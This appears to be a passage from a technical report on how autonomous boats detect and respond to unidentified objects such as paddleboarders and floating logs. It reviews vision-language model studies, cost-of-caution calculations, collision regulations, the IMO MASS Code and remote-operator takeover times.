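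Miller and colleagues found that adding more and more names to the list of prompts made the models worse, both at naming the listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning*, distinguish open-vocabulary learning from out-of-distribution detection. An open-vocabulary detector can find a new kind of object once someone names it, while an out-of-distribution monitor has to flag an object nobody has named.

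Whether these models find debris on water at all matters more than whether they label it correctly, because a log outlined as "boat" still reaches the route planner.

### Finding debris by description

For *CANSURF*, Aljundi, Elemam and colleagues (2026) filmed aluminium cans floating up to 13 metres away, mostly in swimming pools, and compared several detectors. Training on 4,000 ordinary photographs of cans did very little to help a detector find the floating ones, and its F1 score was only 7. The same design trained on floating cans scored 90, though that figure may be inflated because frames from the same videos appeared in both the training and validation sets.

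Open-vocabulary detectors didn't solve the problem. YOLO-World, a fast one, confused many objects and parts of the background, and adding synonyms such as "soda can" and "beverage can" improved its recall by only about 5 per cent. Grounding DINO performed poorly and processed 1.9 frames a second, compared with 133.5 for the specially trained detector.

VLMs have also done badly on floating waste. Shuvo, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *WADE*, photographed ponds, canals and rivers at 390 places in rural Bangladesh and labelled ten kinds of floating material, including wood debris. They asked six VLMs to draw a box around every piece and name it. Without extra training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but it correctly located and named only 11 per cent of the objects. It drew nearly as many boxes as there were objects, so most of its boxes were wrong. In 78 per cent of the images, it also reported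 at least one kind of material that wasn't there.

A small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, found 2.5 per cent of the objects before training on these images and 23 per cent afterwards. Without this training, adding written advice to the prompt on how to recognise each category lowered the figure from 2.5 to 1.4 per cent, and the model drew fewer bounding boxes.

The smartphone photographs show about six objects each on average and often include small pieces tangled in plants, so the test is harder in some ways than finding one log in open water. It also requires a predicted box to overlap the true one by at least half of their combined area, while a vessel could use a vaguer answer, such as "something floating ahead on the left". Still, the results give reason not to assume that a model trained on internet pictures of driftwood will notice a log in front of the bow.

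### How Semantic Lookout chooses a path

Christensen and colleagues' study of Semantic Lookout is the fullest test of VLMs on a vessel. After an alert, the system selects one short, cautious manoeuvre to keep the vessel safe until a remote operator takes over. It doesn't replace the detector or the planner.

The alert compares descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. GPT-4o writes one sentence about whatever in the camera image matters for navigation, and a second model turns the sentence into an embedding e. The software compares it with the embeddings eᵢ of 1,000 sentences describing ordinary scenes and calculates

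$$s=1-\max_i\frac{e_i\cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold, which means that even the most similar stored sentence is too different. Christensen and colleagues scored each ordinary sentence against the other 999 and set the threshold at 0.2375, the value that 95 per cent of the scores stayed below.

They tested the alert on 100 other ordinary images and ten that they had edited to add hazards, such as floating containers, ice sheets and a burning dock. It caught all ten hazards and raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of the ordinary images. Ten scenes are too few to show that the alert is reliable, since a system that catches only 74 per cent of hazards would catch all ten about one time in 20. The alert processes an image every one to two seconds, so a 4 per cent false-alarm rate would mean 72 to 144 wrongly flagged images an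 hour, although many would probably come in runs from the same scene.

The alert also depends on what GPT-4o includes in its sentence. If it describes a scene with a half-sunk log as calm water with a wooded shore, the embedding resembles those of ordinary scenes and the system raises no alert. GPT-4o is more likely to mention a paddleboarder, but the system may still not raise an alert if the stored sentences include kayakers.

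After an alert, the software uses eWaSR, the lightweight water-segmentation network, to mark the water in a single forward image. It then generates short, straight paths ahead of the bow and discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything else. It keeps up to 15 well-spaced paths and draws them on the image with numbers. Zero means holding position.

The 40-pixel margin represents a smaller sideways distance at close range, where the vessel has the least room. With the 1,920-pixel focal length from the earlier collision examples, the margin is 21 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and 2.1 metres at 100 metres.

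The VLM receives the image with numbered paths and a prompt. It returns the number of a path and three descriptions of at most 15 words each, covering what is in the scene, why it matters and what the vessel should do. The prompt instructs the model to prefer zero, which means holding position, if it is uncertain. The vessel also holds position if the model takes too long, gives an unusable answer or has no safe path to choose from. Otherwise the vessel follows the chosen path at one knot without replanning, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

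On the vessel, the system makes one call to the model. In most of the path tests, Christensen and colleagues made three calls and used the majority choice, or defaulted to holding position if all three differed.

### Recognising the hazard

The main tests used 40 scenes from a sheltered harbour, filmed from milliAmpère, a five-metre research vessel. Ten showed a real diver-down flag and ten a real person in the water. The researchers used an image-editing model to add fires to another ten and warning signs to the last ten. They tested 21 combinations of models and reasoning settings, with three calls for each scene.

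People wrote down the hazard, its implications and a safe response for every scene. GPT-5 then compared each model's answer with that text and gave three marks between 0 and 1, which made up an awareness score:

$$A=0.5\,A_{\text{hazard}}+0.25\,A_{\text{implication}}+0.25\,A_{\text{action}}$$

GPT-5 had the best average score, 0.866, at both its high and medium reasoning settings. It took 59 seconds to answer at the high setting and 30 seconds at the medium one. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in 5.7 seconds. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage because an OpenAI model marked the answers, although the answers weren't labeled by company.

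The models scored much higher on obvious hazards than on subtle ones, a gap the average doesn't show. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on fires, 0.93 on signs and 0.90 on people in the water, but only 0.53 on diver flags. The best score on flags was 0.62, from GPT-5 at its slowest setting. Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 0.9 on fires and signs, but only 0.07 on flags and 0.12 on people in the water.

A model can score around 0.5 on flags without recognising what they mean. The marking scheme gives 0.5 for noticing a general hazard or marker without understanding it, 0.5 for a vague reason and 0.75 for a safe but imprecise action. An answer such as "marker ahead, possible danger, keep clear" would get 0.56 without mentioning divers, slightly more than GPT-4.1's average on flags.

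Christensen and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring quarter of all the calls. It contained 63.7 per cent of the calls on diver flags, 30.4 per cent of those on people in the water, 11.7 per cent of those on signs and 1.4 per cent of those on fires. These figures show which hazards were hardest for the models, but they aren't failure rates, because they include the weak models and depend on the cutoff the researchers chose.

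In many of these answers, the model missed the flag or swimmer or mistook it for a buoy, a marker or clutter. In others, it detected a flag but didn't infer that divers might be below. Some answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard. An operator who read only the recommendation could easily assume that the model had identified it.

The flag, mounted on a blue buoy, was also unusual, and the researchers suspect that such flags are rare in the models' training data. Training on internet data improves coverage of some objects, but that data also has gaps.

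### Choosing a path

At least 11 people rated the numbered paths for each scene. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them approved it. Christensen and colleagues compared the models with simple rules that ignore the hazard, such as always holding position or always taking the path farthest to starboard. These are the numbers of scenes in which each method's choice was acceptable:

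| Scenes | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-4.1 | Always hold position | Always keep to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (10) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Sign (10) | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Person in the water (10) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Diver flag (10) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All (40) | 27 | 18 | 18 | 20 |

GPT-5 at its low setting did best, choosing an acceptable path in 68 per cent of scenes (95 per cent confidence interval 52 to 80), compared with 45 per cent (31 to 60) for always holding position and 50 per cent (35 to 65) for always keeping to starboard. The intervals are wide and overlap. GPT-5 chose one of the raters' favourite paths in 48 per cent of scenes.

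The lead over the simple rules may be smaller than it looks. The researchers picked the best of 21 combinations using the same 40 scenes they scored them on, and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. GPT-5 at its high setting, which recognised hazards slightly better, chose an acceptable path in only 55 per cent of scenes. Prompt wording also changed the share of acceptable choices for GPT-5 at the low setting, from 68 per cent to 70 with a neutral prompt and to 59 with one that encouraged the model to move.

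A model can describe hazards well and still be poor at avoiding them. GPT-4.1 had one of the best awareness scores, but its path results match those of always holding position in every category, which suggests that it nearly always chose that option. Holding position is often sensible, but the raters accepted it in only one of the ten diver-flag scenes.

A fixed rule of keeping to starboard did better than GPT-5 near diver flags and people in the water. The rule doesn't use any information about the hazard, so its success probably reflects where the flags and swimmers happened to be in these scenes. In the ten sign scenes, the rule was acceptable only once. Still, GPT-5 hasn't yet shown that it can steer safely around people in the water, since it did worse there than a fixed rule.

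### Fires and the runs on the water

For the ten fire scenes, the researchers used a simpler measure, distance from the fire, because moving away is clearly right. They simulated a vessel following the chosen path at one knot. After a minute, GPT-5's choices took it 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average. Keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer, while holding position left the distance unchanged.

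Results varied a lot between scenes. GPT-5's best choice gained 19.5 metres, more than half of the total gain across the ten scenes, and its worst lost 0.9 metres. In the first ten seconds, its choices brought the vessel 0.3 metres closer on average. All the available paths start ahead of the bow, so the vessel can't back away from a fire in front of it.

Christensen and colleagues then tried the system on milliAmpère itself, in five runs with a diver flag. They raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test the automatic alert. GPT-5 at its medium setting took about 30 seconds to choose a path. In the run they describe in detail, it identified the flag, inferred that there might be divers and chose a path to the left of the buoy. In all five runs, a remote operator took control and brought the vessel safely to a dock.

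The runs show that the parts work together on a real vessel, at least in sheltered water. But even a good explanation can be hard to use. Operators found the model's text too long to read while deciding what to do, and several weren't sure whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion.

### What this means for paddleboarders and debris

Semantic Lookout's main tests included neither paddleboarders nor debris. The closest match to a paddleboarder was a person in the water, a hazard the stronger models recognised well. A standing paddler is bigger and easier to see than a swimmer's head, and pictures of paddleboarding are common online, so a VLM could plausibly correct a detector that has mistaken a paddleboarder for a boat, and add that the paddler might fall in. It is much less certain that the VLM would then choose a good path, because GPT-5 did so in only five of the ten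 scenes with people in the water.

The outlook is worse for debris. Floating containers appeared only in the edited images used to test the alert, and that test didn't measure whether a model could steer around them. The software also relies on eWaSR's water mask to draw its numbered paths. If eWaSR classifies a log as water, a path can run straight across it, and avoiding the log then depends on the VLM detecting it. The poor results on floating waste suggest that the VLM would often miss it.

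VLMs can also be too slow for a moving vessel. In the earlier example with the 90-degree lens, a vessel at 20 knots first detects a standing paddler at 204 metres and debris at 24 metres. It travels 59 metres in the 5.7 seconds GPT-4.1 takes to respond. GPT-5 at the low setting takes about 17 seconds, during which the vessel travels 177 metres. That leaves 27 metres to the paddler, far less than the 74 the example vessel needs to stop. The vessel therefore has to slow down before it queries the VLM, and for debris even the fastest answer would arrive after the collision. Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the vessel starts from rest.

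VLMs are therefore better suited to correcting misclassifications than to finding missed objects. They can help interpret an object that the vessel has already detected and has time to examine. A narrower lens or a closer crop of the image might also help them find small objects, but the models in the study received only the single forward view.

### Trials since Semantic Lookout

All the models in the Semantic Lookout tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Newer models may well recognise diver flags more often and answer faster. But they can't recognise a log that covers less than a pixel, and any that run on a remote server still depend on the vessel's data connection.

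No one appears to have published a test of 2026 models on unexpected hazards filmed from a vessel. Even Shuvo and colleagues' August 2026 paper tested older commercial models. Smaller models that can run on board would not need the data link. However, *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026) tested several on video from a real drone and USV, and reports that the lightest struggled with complex scenes and fine detail.

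In most other recent work, the vessel is told what to look for. In *RiverVLN* (2026), a USV follows written directions past landmarks such as bridge openings. Lin and Kim (2026), in *Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, tested a simulated vessel that approaches an object described by an operator, such as a yellow buoy near a dock. Grounding DINO proposes candidates, a filter removes reflections and other distractions typical of harbours, and CLIP checks the remaining candidates against the description. The vessel reached the right target in 90 to 97 per cent of attempts, depending on the task. In the hardest task, success fell from 90 to 40 per cent without the filter and to 50 per cent without the CLIP check.

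Open-vocabulary detection on a vessel therefore seems to need a lot of help from maritime software even when an operator has described the target in advance, and no operator will have described an unexpected log. Christensen and colleagues' method could provide a first test if someone added two more sets of scenes, with paddleboarders and logs filmed at measured distances, and recorded how close each had to be before the model mentioned it.

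## What the vessel should do about an object it cannot identify

A vessel that detects an object it can't identify can keep its course and monitor the object, slow down, steer clear, hold position or call an operator. Each response can be right or dangerous, depending on where the vessel is.

### Five responses

Keeping course and watching is safe only while the vessel still has room to stop. In the earlier example with the 90-degree lens, a boat at 20 knots first detects a standing paddler at 204 metres and needs 74 metres to stop, so it can watch for about 12 seconds. It first detects low debris at 24 metres, which is too late to stop.

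Slowing down is usually the best first response, because it gives the vessel more time and makes any impact less violent. But a boat that skims over the surface at speed makes a large wake as it settles back into the water, so it should finish slowing well before it reaches a paddler. A boat steered by a rudder also becomes hard to control at very low speed.

Avoiding an unidentified object takes little time, but the software has to determine where the object is, which way it is moving and whether the water beside it is clear. The object may also be part of something larger, so the vessel should leave plenty of room. A float, for example, can mark the end of a net.

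Holding position is often not the safest response. A vessel holding position by satellite navigation stays still relative to the seabed, while anything afloat drifts with the current. In a two-knot current, a swimmer 30 metres upstream reaches the hull in about 30 seconds, and the propellers are turning to keep the vessel in place. In surf, a stopped boat tends to swing side-on to the waves, which can roll it over or carry it into bathers. In a busy channel, it becomes an unexpected obstacle for the ship behind, which may need more than a kilometre to stop. A large autonomous ship can't stop quickly for a paddler either. Christensen and colleagues accept that a vessel can't always stop and wait for a person to take over.

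Calling an operator brings in better judgement, but the vessel still has to do something until the operator is ready.

### When caution is worth its cost

A simple rule is to take the cautious action when

$$p\,H>C$$

where p is the probability that the object is a person, H is the harm of hitting one and C is the cost of caution. The vessel should therefore act whenever p is greater than C/H.

Suppose a vessel travelling at 20 knots near a beach detects an upright shape in its path. The software gives a 30 per cent chance that the shape is a person and a 70 per cent chance that it is a buoy. Slowing to 5 knots for two minutes delays the vessel by 90 seconds, which might cost $20. If the owner values a life at $10 million, roughly the scale that US regulators use, the expected harm of carrying on is $3 million, so the vessel should slow down.

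The threshold in this example is 1 in 500,000, so the vessel should slow down even if the software is 99.9 per cent sure that the shape is a buoy. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 1.5 million encounters without an error to show that the label "buoy" was reliable enough to justify carrying on. When slowing down has so little downside, the label hardly affects the decision. A buoy marked on the chart at the same position would be better evidence.

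The low dark patch offshore is different. Most such patches are shadows on waves. Suppose that one in a million is a person and one in 10,000 is a log that would cause $50,000 of damage. The rule then needs a second term for damage to the vessel:

$$p\,H+d\,D>C$$

where d is the probability of damaging debris and D is the cost of the damage. The expected loss is $10 from the first term and $5 from the second. That doesn't justify a $20 slowdown, but it does justify shifting course by a few metres at a cost of $1. After a flood, logs might be ten times as common. The expected loss would then be $60, and slowing down would be worth it.

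Both examples rest on three assumptions: the vessel would hit the object if it carried on, caution is certain to prevent this, and caution creates no danger of its own. If stopping in a channel carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal collision with the ship behind, the cost of stopping rises by $1,000. Stopping would still be justified for the upright shape but not for the dark patch.

The weakest input is p, the probability that the object is a person. A network's confidence score is not a reliable probability for an unfamiliar object, so developers should start from records of how often upright shapes in the area turn out to be people. The owner has a conflict of interest in choosing H, the harm assigned to a collision, because the owner pays for delays while the paddler bears most of the harm. A regulator is therefore better placed to choose it.

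### Treating every unidentified object as a person

A simpler policy is to treat every unidentified object as a person until there is good evidence that it isn't. This suits waters near a beach, where people are often in the water, and the software doesn't need to estimate the probability that the object is a person.

Slowing down for every unidentified object in view would waste a lot of time on false alarms. Mask2Former left 24 per cent of the objects in the LaRS test unidentified, and most of those were boats. At that rate, a vessel that meets 200 objects a day would slow down 48 times and lose 72 minutes. If it slowed down only for unidentified objects near its route, and 1 in 20 were that close, it would do so two or three times a day and lose less than four minutes.

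The software also has to filter out glitter on the water before it applies the policy. WaSR-T, a water-segmentation network that uses several frames, still produced about one false patch for every five frames. At ten frames a second, the policy would treat about two false patches as people every second.

The policy's larger weakness is that it covers only objects that the software marks as unidentified. Of the 158 paddleboards in the LaRS test, Mask2Former left 39 unnamed and gave 55 the wrong name. A vessel following the policy would be careful around the 39 but could treat the 55 as boats or piers. The policy also doesn't cover a log that the network labels as water.

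A better version would depend on the object's size instead of its label. The vessel would treat any small object near its route as a possible person unless independent evidence, such as a charted position, an AIS signal or a speed no paddler could reach, ruled that out. It would slow down for every such object but call the operator only if the object stayed in its way or appeared to be in trouble. Slowing down costs a few dollars, while each unnecessary call makes the operator less likely to respond to the next one.

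### What the collision regulations require

The COLREGs impose duties that apply to unidentified objects. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means that suit the conditions, so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision.

Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the vessel can take effective action and stop within a suitable distance. The factors include visibility, traffic, sea state and how well the vessel manoeuvres. For vessels with radar, they also include the chance that the radar won't detect small vessels, ice or other floating objects far enough away. A developer can apply the same reasoning to a camera that detects debris at only 24 metres.

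Under Rule 8, a vessel must act in ample time and change course or speed by enough for another vessel to notice easily. It should avoid a series of small changes, so repeatedly shifting course around dark patches may confuse others nearby. The rule also requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation, which supports slowing before trying to identify the object.

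The manoeuvring rules in the COLREGs mainly cover encounters between vessels, and a swimmer or a log is not a vessel. But a lookout who watched only for vessels could hardly make a full appraisal of the situation, and the COLREGs also require the ordinary precautions of good seamanship.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether cameras and software can count as a proper lookout. Some argue that "sight and hearing" means human senses, since Rule 5 covers instruments separately under "all available means". On this view, a person must keep watch, though perhaps from shore through live video and sound. Others argue that the rule requires a result without specifying who or what must achieve it, so software that fully appraises the situation would comply.

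The second reading is plausible, but current evidence suggests that software would struggle to meet the standard alone. KNet, the best obstacle-finding network in the original LaRS tests, missed about one obstacle in five. A system with cameras but no microphones also can't hear a paddler's shout or another vessel's horn.

### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, so its provisions use "should". According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), member states will first gain experience with the code. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to take effect on 1 January 2032.

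The Code covers cargo ships under the main international safety convention, SOLAS. It does not cover passenger ferries, high-speed cargo craft, warships or ships that governments use only for non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it as far as practicable to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, but many of the small USVs that work close to beaches will fall outside its main scope.

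Christensen and colleagues quote the 2024 draft, but most of the provisions they rely on were kept. An autonomous system should still be able to detect whether it is operating within its operational design domain, the conditions under which it can work as intended. A ship that leaves its operational envelope, which describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, should enter a predefined fallback state and be able to notify the crew on board and the remote operators when it does so.

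The draft's override provision required navigation systems to be "capable of being overridden at all times". The final text calls for the systems to be overridable from any location where someone can control navigation, by simple and independent means that let people take control immediately. The change may make little practical difference, because another provision says that the responsible crew and operators should always be able and prepared to take over.

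An unidentified object doesn't automatically trigger the fallback state. If one system leaves its design domain but the ship as a whole stays within its envelope, the Code treats this only as a degraded state. Its examples of design conditions include wind, wave height and geographical boundaries. A developer would have to add a condition such as "no unidentified object within 200 metres of the route" and define the response, but the system still wouldn't detect a departure from the design domain if its network labelled a log as water.

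The Code also doesn't settle the dispute about lookouts. It allows remote operators to keep watch without being on board, which supports the view that a lookout can be ashore. For software, it calls for "adequate situational awareness" and a means of complying with the COLREGs, but it doesn't specify whether software alone can satisfy Rule 5. Even if it did, the Code is non-mandatory and can't amend that rule.

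Under another provision, ships should keep electronic data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct automated decisions. The record of a near miss with a floating log could still be lost after a month if nobody noticed the incident.

### Approving a learned detector

Governments can let recognised organisations issue the Code's safety certificates. These organisations are usually classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The Code requires a test plan that accounts for "incorrect and unexpected inputs" and fallback states, and it doesn't allow simulation to replace full-scale tests. It doesn't list the objects a detector must find or set a maximum miss rate.

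DNV's *AI on Watch* describes a student contest and is not approval guidance, but it gives some insight into one classification society's priorities. In March 2025, DNV gave nine teams 464 labelled images from a Hurtigruten ship and 24 hours to build a detector. It told them to put recall before precision, so that the detector would find every potential obstacle even if it got the class wrong. Once recall was high, precision would matter for following the COLREGs, which treat a boat under sail differently from one using its engine.

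DNV's main score, mean average precision, didn't match that advice because it counts a correctly outlined obstacle as an error if the label is wrong. None of the ten classes was for paddleboards, swimmers or debris, though one was "unspecified". The test set had only about 46 images.

A contest doesn't have to meet the standard of an approval test, but the mismatch shows why an approval test should score detection separately from identification. The test should then check whether misidentifying an object leads to unsafe manoeuvres. No public classification rule seems to set a minimum detection distance for paddleboarders or floating debris.

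### How long a person takes to take over

Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention is moving from fully unmanned ships to vessels that people supervise or support remotely. These vessels depend heavily on how quickly an operator can understand a situation and act.

A 2024 experiment by Shyshova and others on highly automated inland vessels, summarised by Christensen and colleagues, suggested that operators take more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. A 2025 survey by Wróbel and others suggested that on conventional merchant ships, responding and regaining an understanding of the situation could take minutes, including the time to reach the controls. Its estimates varied widely, and an operator already seated at a screen should be faster.

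In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) tested gamers and navigators in simulations that required them to intervene. Participants monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to act. Some had a decision-support system.

Veitch and colleagues found that performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Monitoring time affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. That is mildly reassuring, since *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover Preliminary Results* (2025) describes it as widely accepted that people supervise highly automated systems poorly because their minds drift. But 30 minutes of monitoring is much shorter than a normal watch, which often lasts four hours.

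Alerts can also overlap when one operator supervises several vessels. Suppose each vessel raises six alerts an hour and each alert takes two minutes to handle. Each vessel would occupy the operator for a fifth of the time. If there are three vessels and their alerts are independent, an alert from one has a 36 per cent chance of arriving while at least one of the others also needs attention. With one alert an hour from each vessel, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Reducing false alarms may therefore help the operator of a small fleet more than a better control screen would.

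The Code sets no limit on the number of ships, but if a centre has approval for its operators to control one, adding a second may require a review of the assumptions behind that approval. Under the Code, operators should also have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take responsibility, but it doesn't specify how many seconds that means. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

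### Slowing down before anyone answers

With the 90-degree lens, an operator who needs 20 seconds to take over a boat travelling at 20 knots would gain control at about the moment it hit the paddler. With debris, the operator would have only 2.3 seconds before impact.

The highest speed that leaves room for a response follows from the earlier stopping formula. If the object is first detectable at distance D, the total delay before braking is τ and the boat slows at rate a, then

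$$v_{\max}=-a\tau+\sqrt{a^2\tau^2+2aD}$$

With a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared and a two-second delay for the boat's own response, the limits are:

| Who starts the braking | Standing paddler (204 m) | Swimmer's head (30 m) | Low debris (24 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 36 knots | 12 knots | 10 knots |
| Operator, after 20 seconds | 15 knots | 2.6 knots | 2.1 knots |
| Operator, after 60 seconds | 6.2 knots | 0.9 knots | 0.8 knots |
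| Operator, after 3 minutes | 2.2 knots | 0.3 knots | 0.3 knots |

At these limits the vessel stops just short of the object, so a real vessel would need to go slower to leave a margin. The 36-knot limit also does not account for the wake or the possibility that the paddler falls in, after which the swimmer's limit applies.

No practical vessel can travel slowly enough to rely on an operator to brake for swimmers or debris, so the software has to call the operator and act without waiting for a response. If the boat detects the paddler at 204 metres and automatically slows from 20 knots to 5, it reaches her about 62 seconds after detection instead of 20. That is slightly more than the longer window in the study by Veitch and colleagues. The operator can use that time to decide whether to pass, wait or offer help. If no one responds, the software should steer the boat clear or stop it before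 it reaches her.

Automatic slowing can't do the same for debris at 20 knots, because the boat covers about 21 of the 24 metres of detection distance before it starts to slow, so it has to be going slowly already. Where logs are likely, such as at a river mouth after a flood, the example boat should stay below 10 knots even with automatic braking. With a 30-degree lens, it detects the same debris at 90 metres and the limit rises to about 22 knots, as long as no wave hides the log.
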